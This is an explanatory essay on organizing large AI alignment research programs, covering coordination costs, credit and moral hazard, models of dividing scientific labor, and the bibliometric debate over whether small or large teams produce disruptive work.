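# How to Organize Large AI Safety Research Efforts: Evidence from Big Science and Team Studies

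## What a large research effort is and what its founders can choose

A large research effort is a program in which many research teams, usually in several organizations, work toward a goal that no single team could reach alone. Well-known examples are the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Scholars call the general practice team science, which the US National Academies define in *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) as "collaborative, interdependent research conducted by more than one individual". This covers anything from two co-authors to thousands of physicists. For larger efforts, the National Academies borrow the term "multiteam system" from organizational science, meaning two or more teams that depend on one another and share an overall goal. Such a system has more resources and specialists than one team but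 is harder to run, partly because its teams' goals can conflict.

Researchers have proposed an effort on this scale for AI alignment. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Machine learning supplies the systems and the methods for training them, and cognitive science studies the human intentions and judgments that the systems should follow. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, also supports mathematicians and economists. Under its *Learning Theory* agenda, the fund supports mathematical work on how training shapes later behavior, because a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. Under its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda, it supports work that treats AI agents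 as strategic actors and looks for incentives that would steer them to good outcomes.

The people who do this work are spread across many organizations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists more than twenty that produce AI safety papers, including the companies Anthropic, Google and Meta, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the UK AI Security Institute. The Alignment Project's first call for proposals drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners include a nonprofit building an AI system with a built-in checker, economists at Yale and MIT, and a Stanford group that wants to make training more predictable. The founders of a joint effort therefore start with people who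 already have employers, habits and rivals.

### Coordination, credit and leadership

Founders make many decisions, from salaries to the choice of city. Research on collaboration can help them mainly with coordination, credit and leadership.

Coordination concerns who must agree with whom, and how often. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines it as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. Malone and Crowston sort dependencies by kind and match each kind with ways of handling it. Groups that need the same scarce machine, for example, can take turns in order of arrival, receive fixed time slots, let a manager decide or bid against one another. When one group's output is another group's input, the two can agree on a standard format. Suppose five groups in an alignment effort share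 one set of tests for deceptive behavior in AI models. Founders could require all five to approve every change to the tests at a weekly meeting, or they could let one group maintain the tests and publish a new version twice a year. The weekly meeting takes more time, but the twice-yearly release leaves four groups with tests they may not like. The time and effort people spend on keeping their work compatible is called coordination cost. Founders determine much of this cost when they divide up the work, because that division creates the dependencies.

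Credit determines who gets rewarded for what, through authorship, jobs, promotion, prizes and money. One option is consortium authorship, which means publishing under the name of the whole project or listing every member as an author. This is generous to the engineer who kept the shared software running, but a hiring committee at another university cannot distinguish that engineer's contribution from that of the person who had the idea. Founders only partly control credit, because other institutions decide how much a publication counts on a CV. The National Academies concluded that current university policies on tenure, promotion and authorship appear to discourage researchers from joining collaborative teams. That conclusion rests on published analyses and testimony from invited experts, so it is better evidence that the complaint is widespread than of how much collaboration the policies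 prevent.

Leadership covers who decides, who can overrule them and how they are replaced. For example, a director might choose projects alone for a five-year term, while a council of the funding governments can reject the budget and refuse a second term. *The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) compared 53 collaborations among institutions in physics and neighboring sciences and sorted them into four types, from bureaucratic to participatory. Where members depended more on each other to collect data, analyze it and communicate results, leadership was less centralized and rules were less formal. The comparison does not show whether the projects would have done better if organized differently. Particle physics collaborations were overwhelmingly participatory, while the other three types drew mostly on several disciplines, and the paper concluded that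 nobody should generalize from particle physics to scientific collaboration at large.

Founders can settle much of this before work starts by writing a collaboration plan, an agreement among the partners on roles, decisions, data, authorship and disputes.

### Kinds of work and kinds of organization

Which choices make sense depends on whether the work is production or exploratory. Production work, such as sequencing DNA, uses a known method and produces output that can be counted. A manager can split it into similar pieces, set a quota for each site and see which ones fall behind. In exploratory work, researchers do not yet know which approach will work or how they would recognize success. Quotas are of little use, and a discovery in one group can make another group's plan for the year pointless.

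In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) use a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts reliably agree on whether an answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is correct. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. This distinction only partly overlaps with the previous one, since a proof is easy to check but may take years of exploration to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, measure it and try again. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so alignment researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues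 also consider human judgment systematically unreliable in deciding which research directions deserve money. The director of an alignment effort would therefore get poor feedback on decisions that are central to the job.

Some alignment research has a countable output, and AI agents can now do part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, with 28 human researchers as the comparison group. The results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which the paper lists as a limitation. If agents take over more of the measurable tasks, the work left for a human organization will be more exploratory than alignment research as a whole is today.

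Founders also choose a legal and physical form. A central laboratory is one organization that employs the researchers, owns the equipment and sets the agenda. A consortium is a group of separate organizations that commit people or money to one research program. Members may pay in cash or make in-kind contributions of equipment, staff or services. In a federated structure, semi-independent research groups choose their own methods but share facilities, standards or funding. Real projects mix these forms. The Alignment Project's funders form a consortium, in which OpenAI, Microsoft and several government agencies have put money into a common fund of £27 million, but its grantees work separately. *Coordinative Entities*, a study of data-intensive research in four fields, describes five recurring forms, including the federation and the facility, and finds that scientists use different ones for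 different activities.

### What "productive" can mean

Comparing how well different ways of organizing research work requires measuring output, and the available measures disagree. Papers are the easiest to count. Citations give some information about whether other researchers used the work, but the National Academies warn that a few highly cited papers can inflate a team's total and that citations do not necessarily reflect quality or originality. Patents show that an idea has a practical use, but a young field yields more of them than an old one regardless of how good its teams are. Some evaluators also count grants won, although grants are an input to research.

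A dataset or tool that a thousand laboratories use can matter more than any paper its makers wrote, and counting papers will miss most of its value. Adoption by others, such as in a hospital or a company's training process, is closer to what funders want, but it comes late. Changes to how a team works usually take months or years to affect its output, and effects on society can take decades, by which time many other causes have intervened. Everyone would prefer to measure whether the problem was solved, but that works only when people agree beforehand on what would count as a solution. Evidence about AI research is also limited because companies do much of it and rarely release data that link their management practices to results.

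Safety research is even harder to score. A team that builds a better model can show what the model does. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem, in which researchers must show that a system will not fail badly even when someone pushes it to. No finite set of tests can establish this for a general-purpose system. When people heed a warning and the accident does not happen, there is little evidence that the warning mattered.

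The most useful result may also be a negative one. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published research notes on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals in the hope that each matches a concept a person would recognize. The team had invested heavily in these tools, as had much of the field. It tested whether they helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training examples. A much simpler tool, the linear probe, was nearly perfect. The autoencoders did worse, and retraining them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team did not consider the material a good fit for a paper, but it moved its own effort elsewhere and suggested that the field had over-invested in the technique.

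Later work points the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test with known answers and found that the tools recovered only 9 percent of the true features. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reported that the DeepMind team had turned to work it could check against concrete tasks. An evaluator who counted papers would have given the original notes no credit. This single episode does not show how often negative results go unpublished altogether.

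Substitute scores do not solve the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that only 38 percent of the benchmarks reviewed ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard. Independent checking is scarce too. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, and by Navaie's interval the true rate of such citations could be as high as about 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

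Bowkis and colleagues also point out that when studies share assumptions and methods, their errors are correlated, so ten agreeing studies may provide little more evidence than one. They worry most about research by AI agents, which can share the same training, but they note that human researchers share biases too. A joint effort that persuades all its groups to use the same methods is easier to coordinate, but its combined evidence may be weaker, and the usual measures of output would not show this.

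### Selection on success

People who design new projects tend to look at famous ones, which became famous because they worked. Drawing lessons only from such cases creates a bias called selection on success. Suppose 50 research projects each put all their money into one approach, and another 50 spread theirs across several. One in five of the concentrated projects succeeds and produces 10 units of useful results, while the rest produce nothing. The other 50 projects produce 2 units each, so both strategies average 2 units. If historians remember only projects that produced 5 or more units, they will remember ten projects, all of them concentrated. A reader of those histories will conclude that concentration produces 10 units per project, five times its true average.

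*Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) makes this argument about companies. When only survivors are studied, risky practices that are unrelated to performance across all companies can look beneficial, and concentrating resources can look better than diversifying them. Careful scholars make this error too. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. A founder may still have good reasons to make a concentrated bet, for instance when only a breakthrough is worth having, but the famous projects can't be used to estimate its chance of success.

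Several kinds of evidence bear on how to organize research, and each has a main weakness. Formal models of how the gains and costs of collaboration grow with the number of people are only as good as their assumptions. Publication records cover enormous numbers of teams, but they include only published work, and large teams differ from small ones in much besides size. Surveys of funded projects provide details from inside the collaborations, though they often rely on participants' accounts of their own success. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but they mostly involve small groups and short tasks. Case histories show how decisions played out over years in projects of the right size, but there are few of them, and they are the most affected by the selection of successful projects. Existing joint alignment efforts are the closest match in subject, but most are too new to have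 shown whether they work.

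## Why adding researchers brings both gains and costs: the theory

Researchers team up partly because nobody can learn everything that a hard problem requires. The economist Benjamin Jones built a theory on this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). In his theory, everyone starts out knowing little and must first learn what earlier researchers discovered, so each generation has more to learn than the last. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

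Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Inventors working alone switched fields less often over time. Age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. Teams were larger in fields with more earlier knowledge to absorb, but inventors in those fields did not start later. Jones argues that a field that required extra years of study for the same income would lose recruits, so people entering it study about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower part of it. The patents are good evidence that specialists increasingly need partners, but much weaker evidence about organizations of hundreds, since the average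 patent in 1999 had fewer than three inventors.

### Links between people

Collaborators have to keep in touch, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 40 researchers in one group form 780 pairs. If founders divide them into five teams of eight, each team has 28 pairs, or 140 in all. Connecting one liaison from each team with the other liaisons adds 10 more, for a total of 150 links. If every linked pair talked for half an hour a week, each person in the single group would spend 19.5 hours a week talking. In the divided group, ordinary members would spend 3.5 hours and liaisons 5.5. The difference widens as the group grows. In one group, 80 researchers form 3,160 pairs, but ten teams of eight with liaisons need only 325 links.

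No real group of 40 keeps every pair in touch, because many members' work does not depend on one another's. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of pairs in contact, and surveys of funded projects are a better guide to how much time coordination takes.

Dividing the group also has drawbacks. In the example, 630 pairs of people in different teams lose their direct link, and news between them must pass through two liaisons, who must understand it and see that it matters. This is harmless if the five teams study separate questions. But suppose one team trains AI models while another builds a detector for deception in those models. A change in the training method could make the detector useless, and the person who made the change might not know that anyone relied on the old method. The founders would then need either more links between the teams, which brings back some of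 the communication work, or teams that each contain both trainers and detector builders. The National Academies repeat a 2015 recommendation that leaders of dispersed groups consider giving some tasks to semi-independent units at each site, to reduce constant electronic communication. This helps only to the extent that the work can be split into fairly separate pieces.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy put the gain and the cost into one equation. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits specialization, since a village cannot keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, replied that in modern economies the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. In their model, n identical workers divide the tasks needed to make a product. With fewer tasks each, they become better at them, so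 output per member, B, rises with team size and with general knowledge, H. The coordination cost per member, C, also rises with team size, because larger teams have more shirking, more members who hold out for a bigger share and more failures of communication. Net output per member is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

and the best team size is the one at which the gain from a further member just equals the extra cost. To see how this behaves, take some invented numbers, with B equal to 10√n and C equal to n. A person working alone nets 9 units, members of a team of 25 net 25 each, and members of a team of 100 net nothing. If new knowledge raises B to 12√n, the best size grows from 25 to 36. If instead a better way of working halves the coordination cost, the best size jumps to 100.

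Making coordination easier can therefore matter more than recruitment, and Becker and Murphy give examples of how people do it. Historians could become more expert by each studying only a few years, but they would then need constant help from specialists in neighboring years, so they study longer, more self-contained periods. Some economists who work on law take law degrees, which reduces their need to coordinate with lawyers. Fewer health economists become doctors, because a medical degree costs much more. An alignment program could likewise pay machine learning researchers to study some game theory, provided the training were short.

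Becker and Murphy illustrated their argument with cases like these but did not measure coordination costs. They also assumed that the product needs every task and that everyone knows what the tasks are. These assumptions suit production work, but much of exploratory research is finding out what the tasks are, so a founder cannot calculate the best team size in advance.

### Shared credit and individual effort

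Shirking gets worse when people share a reward. The standard analysis is *Moral Hazard in Teams*, by the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982). Moral hazard is the temptation to put in less effort when someone else bears part of the consequences. Border's notes on Holmstrom's proof, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe the problem as how to pay team members who can see the team's total output but not one another's effort.

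Suppose ten people share their output equally, and each can make an effort that adds 10 units to the total but is as unpleasant as losing 3. If all ten make the effort, each receives 10 units and is 7 better off than if nobody did. But a member who slacks gains 3 by avoiding the effort and loses only 1, a tenth of the missing output. Everyone has the same reason to slack, so the team may produce nothing. Holmstrom showed that dividing the output differently does not solve this as long as the members share out all of it.

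His remedy breaks that condition. The members agree to share the output if it reaches 100 and to get nothing if it falls short. A member who slacks now loses 10 and saves 3. The penalty works only if an outsider keeps the forfeited output, because otherwise the members would share the 90 units that nine of them had produced. The outsider must also know what full effort would produce and be willing to enforce the penalty.

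These conditions are hard to meet in research, where an excellent team can work hard and find nothing. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. When a manager sees only joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, according to Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*. A funder that cancels a consortium's grant after a missed target acts roughly as Holmstrom's outsider, but if the consortium has a hundred members, the funder has little idea whether idleness or bad luck was the cause.

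*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) discusses repeated cooperation as another solution, alongside an outside enforcer. People who expect to work together again can reward effort and punish slacking themselves. Science relies heavily on this. Researchers choose collaborators partly on what they have heard about them, and a reputation for doing the work brings invitations, jobs and grants. Unlike money, credit does not have to add up to a fixed sum, so two authors of an important paper may each gain more than half of what a single author would have gained.

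Reputation only partly replaces Holmstrom's outsider, because it depends on people seeing who did what. Close colleagues usually can, but consortium authorship hides individual contributions from people outside the project. People who plan to leave the field also have less to lose from a bad reputation.

Reputation also does not reliably lead people to share what they know about their own prospects. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* uses the example of professional cycling, in which each rider knows best how fit he is that day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers had riders support an unwell contender for the overall title on a day when Cavendish himself was strong. Similarly, a research group often knows before its director does that an approach is failing, and it has reason to keep quiet if its reputation and budget depend on that approach.

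### Whitley's two variables

How far these problems apply depends on the field. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), the sociologist Richard Whitley treated the sciences as organizations in which people work for reputation among their colleagues, and compared them on two variables. One is task uncertainty, or how unpredictable the work and its results are. It is high when researchers interpret the same result differently or disagree about which problems matter. The other is mutual dependence, or how much researchers need one another, either to use each other's results and techniques or to win support for their plans.

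Genome sequencing had low task uncertainty because the laboratories had a known method and a clear goal. Their mutual dependence was moderate. Each could sequence its own stretch of DNA, but the stretches had to fit together, so the laboratories could do much of their coordinating through common standards. Collider physicists depend on one another far more, because they share one machine and no group can run a detector alone. They may not know what they will find, but they largely agree on what to look for and what would count as finding it.

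Alignment research has high task uncertainty in both senses. Its groups depend on one another less than physicists do, since most can run experiments separately, though many need AI models and computing power that a few companies control. These are judgments, and sociologists who have tried to use Whitley's variables have found them hard to measure. Still, the comparison suggests a problem with copying collider physics, where researchers can coordinate closely because they already agree on so much. The director of an alignment effort run the same way would have to impose a shared view, which might be wrong.

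### How much groups should talk

When nobody knows which approach will work, it helps if researchers try several. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that sensible individuals may fail to do this. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and toy models, so they all choose crystallography. The community would do better if some of them tried guesswork and models instead.

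Kitcher assumed that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it and then levels off. In one version, n people succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's maximum chance of success and k is how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. If p is 60 percent for crystallography and 30 percent for the models, k is 0.1 and there are 40 chemists, putting everyone on crystallography gives a 59 percent chance of success. The best split puts about 23 people on crystallography and 17 on the models, which raises the chance to about 79 percent.

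The advice changes if a method progresses slowly until enough people have joined. In Kitcher's model, if the better method could absorb the entire workforce before its returns leveled off, the best plan was to put everyone on it. A founder would have to know which case applied, a difficulty Kitcher avoided by imagining an all-knowing ruler of science. He also simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed.

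Without such a measure, credit might still help divide researchers among approaches. Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens have suggested that rewarding whoever succeeds first draws some people to neglected approaches, where they have fewer rivals. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg dispute this. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave quite differently, so the models cannot show that credit for being first produces the best division of labor.

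Kevin Zollman argues in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that researchers may be less likely to abandon a good idea if they hear less from one another. In one example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the two who think it is probably better try it. They are right, but by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. If all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46 percent, so everyone returns to the old treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56 percent and she would have continued.

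Zollman then simulated larger groups, in which each scientist saw only the results of the colleagues they were linked to and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. He compared a ring, in which each person has two neighbors, with a network in which everyone sees all the results. The fully connected groups settled much faster but chose the inferior option more often, because an unlucky run of results reached everyone at once.

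The ring's advantage depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Zollman's new option succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, so the two were very hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations with other values. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. Larger groups gained little from limited communication even with Zollman's original values. With 100 scientists, the ring found the better option in every run and the fully connected network in 99.12 percent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the full network.

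Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that isolating researchers from one another helps only when inquiry is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and theories that are almost equally good. Even then, they thought it better for stubborn researchers to keep testing an unpopular theory, or for a field to demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting one. Both approaches let everyone see all the data.

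Zollman's model may not support isolating alignment researchers, even though alignment looks like a hard case by these criteria. In the model, every experiment gives scientists relevant evidence, although chance results sometimes mislead them. An alignment researcher may run a test many times and still not know whether it measures the right thing. Neither collecting more data of the same kind nor hiding it from colleagues would solve that problem.

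Recent work pays more attention to what researchers share and with whom. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two old theories of combustion. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, a measurement that fitted both theories, and eight observed its change in mass, which favored the oxygen theory. When the agents shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas observers kept favoring the wrong theory. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to prefer the oxygen theory.

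*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) simulated groups of AI agents, varying who could communicate with whom while keeping the agents and tasks the same. The communication structure affected how fast the groups improved and how much diversity of opinion they kept. Concentrated influence helped when the influential agents were competent and hurt when they were not. A powerful research director could likewise help or hurt a project, depending on the director's competence.

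### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

A founder who backs several approaches gets less protection against failure if they all depend on the same assumption. Ten independent approaches that each have a 10 percent chance of working give a 65 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9^10). Suppose instead that all ten assume a model's reasoning can be read from its internal activity. If there is a 50 percent chance that this is false and all ten fail, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of working if it is true, then each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, so none looks worse when judged alone. But the chance that at least one works falls to about 45 percent (0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10)).

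Adding more approaches of the same kind would not fix this. Twenty independent approaches would reach 88 percent, while twenty that share the assumption reach 49 percent and could never pass 50. Varying the assumption helps more. If five approaches rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has its own 50 percent chance of being false, the figure for ten approaches rises to about 56 percent. Some alignment organizations already pursue several approaches at once, but the value of this depends on how little those approaches have in common. That is hard to judge, because researchers are least likely to list the assumptions their whole field shares.

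The calculation also assumes that everyone will recognize a success. Kitcher made the same assumption, which is reasonable when the goal is to find the structure of a molecule. In alignment, an approach might pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose that right approaches always pass and that one in twenty wrong approaches also passes. If 100 approaches each have a 10 percent chance of being right, about 10 right approaches and 4 or 5 wrong ones would pass, so nearly a third of the apparent successes would be false. An effort that funds many approaches therefore needs to spend more on checking them.

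The calculation also keeps the 10 percent fixed however thinly the budget is spread, but ten groups with a tenth of the money each may all fall short of Kitcher's critical mass. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out what the groups learn from one another, and a tool or dataset from a failed approach may be what another group needs to succeed.

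## Publication records on team size, hierarchy and distance

A larger team gains specialists but loses time to coordination, and a founder cannot work out from theory where the balance lies. Researchers look for it in publication databases, which list who wrote tens of millions of papers and the later work that cited each one. They treat a paper's coauthors as a team and use the citations to judge what the team achieved.

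### The disruption index

Counting citations is not enough, because a paper that starts a line of research and a paper that perfects one may collect the same number. The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, tries to tell them apart. If later researchers cite a paper and ignore the work it built on, the paper has displaced that work. If they cite both, it has extended the earlier work. The calculation sorts later papers into F, those that cite the paper but none of its references, B, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R, those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then

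D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, seven of them without its references and three with them, while another ten cite only the references. The score is (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. If the seven and the three changed places, it would be −0.2. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and papers with negative scores developing.

A paper that develops existing ideas can still be a major one. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, report a score of 0.96 for the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and −0.017 for the 2001 paper on the human genome. The genome paper's score is in the bottom 6 percent even though it is close to zero, so most papers must score in a narrow band around zero.

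### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that disruption declined as teams grew. In their earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which used a somewhat smaller collection, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software between solo authors and teams of fifty. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their work took longer to be cited.

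Large teams may do different kinds of science from small ones, such as work that requires building a particle detector. To account for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, adjusting for topic, and nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained. They also found that small teams with government grants were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted. Either way, a funder cannot assume that grants to small groups will produce disruptive work.

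The pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the database did not cover. Researchers in machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research, also publish mainly in proceedings.

### The dispute over reference lists

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) questioned the index in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. After adjusting for changes in citation habits over time, they found that disruption rose weakly with team size, with a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations between papers with two authors and papers with 25. They also objected that Wu and colleagues had ranked papers by percentile, which makes tiny differences in a narrow band of scores look large. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its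 Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short because small teams' papers are slower to attract citations. When they counted citations over longer periods, the relationship turned negative again at about ten years.

In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) drew on about 60 million publications, of which 47 million met its criteria, and argued that the index penalizes long reference lists. Larger teams tend to cite more references. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited some additional background references. Three of the seven later papers that had counted as citing it alone also cite one of the additions, and 20 more papers cite only the additions. The score becomes (4 − 6)/(4 + 6 + 30), or −0.05, so the paper changes from disruptive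 to developing although its findings are the same.

In Huang and Xie's data, the average disruption score fell steeply as the number of references rose to about 30, then stayed near zero. When they shuffled which papers cited which, while nearly preserving the number of citations each paper gave and received, about 85 percent of the fall remained. They also randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, for thirty or without limit. This weakens the objection about short citation periods, at least for the papers published before 1990 on which they ran the full comparison. But deleting references also removes real predecessors, and Huang and Xie present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not an estimate of the causal effect of team size.

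They then proposed a replacement that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To test the measure, they used six lists of recognized breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, and calculated how often a listed paper outranked a randomly chosen ordinary one. Depending on the list, the listed paper ranked higher 94 to 98 percent of the time on the new measure and 26 to 79 percent of the time on the old index, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

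Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, answered the same month with an example from physics. In 1995 Anderson and colleagues used rubidium to make the first Bose–Einstein condensate in a dilute gas, a state in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. Davis and colleagues soon made one in sodium that was more than a hundred times larger, and Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize for this work. Later papers usually cite the sodium paper together with earlier work, and the old index gives it −0.55, while the new measure gives it +0.61.

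The difference comes from averaging over references with very different citation counts. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, and −0.04 against a parallel result in lithium, which has more than 2,000. But it scores +0.89 against an earlier magnetic trap with about 350 citations and +0.96 against an optical trap with about 150. A rarely cited reference almost always gives a famous paper a high score. If a famous paper has 5,000 citations and one of its references has 150, then even if all 150 papers citing the reference also cite the famous paper, the score is (4,850 − 150)/5,000, or 0.94.

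Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, though they report their main results with equal weights. For the four references just listed, weighting by citations changes the average from about +0.3 to about −0.3.

The sodium paper, which Wu and colleagues had already picked in 2017 as a model of developing work, is not an isolated case. Of 511 Nobel Prize papers, 107 counted as developing on the old index, and 106 of those had a positive score on the new measure. Lin, Yang and Wu also showed that ignoring the minus sign on the old index raised its success at picking out Nobel papers from 78 to 89 percent, against 97 percent for the new measure. Prize lists can therefore show that a measure finds important papers, but not that it separates disruptive papers from developing ones. The new measure may even favor highly cited papers directly, since a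 paper with many more citations than its references must score close to +1. Larger teams collect more citations, which could explain some of their advantage on the new measure.

Lin, Yang and Wu compared papers with equally long reference lists among 9.4 million journal articles. At 20, 30 and 40 references, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5 percent most strongly developing, especially when they had ten or more authors. Reference length cannot explain this result, but the result covers only one end of the scale. Nobel papers are overrepresented at both ends of the old index, and papers by large teams could be too. The two sides also disagree on the facts, because Lin, Yang and Wu found no consistent trend in the old index as reference lists grew.

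Analysts who agree on the facts might still disagree about how team size affects disruption, because they must decide whether to adjust for the number of references a paper cites. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains the dilemma. If large teams cite more because they build more closely on earlier work, longer reference lists are part of how size affects disruption, and adjusting for them hides a real effect. If longer lists only reflect changing citation habits, failing to adjust creates a false effect. The paper finds some evidence for the first explanation.

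Some conclusions are consistent with both sides' results. Papers that cite a large team's work also cite the earlier work it built on more often than papers that cite a small team's work do. This is weak evidence that small teams are more original, because reasonable corrections reduce or reverse the difference. Large teams can also produce breakthroughs. In Huang and Xie's data, Nobel Prize papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. The founders of an alignment effort could use this literature to defend either small or large teams, so they should choose a team size on other grounds.

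### Flat teams and hierarchical teams

*Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) compares teams whose members share the thinking with teams in which most members carry out one person's plans. Xu and colleagues collected 89,575 statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which authors report who did what, and looked at which activities the same people tended to combine. Those who conceived a project also tended to design, supervise, interpret and write, and Xu and colleagues classed them as leaders. The rest gave direct support, such as collecting data, or indirect support, such as commenting on drafts. The lead ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors. A ten-author paper with four leaders has a ratio of 0.4, which is about the average.

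Most papers don't state each author's role, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to infer roles from other evidence, such as author order, career length and the share of the paper's references each author had cited before. They applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. The inferred ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ones, so they account for a little under half of the variation.

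Flatter teams wrote more papers that combined rarely connected topics, and their work less often developed existing ideas. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams than in flatter ones, and supporting members published less. Hierarchical teams' papers drew more citations within ten years but fewer after 20. A director whose funders review the program every five years would therefore see the benefits of hierarchy before its drawbacks.

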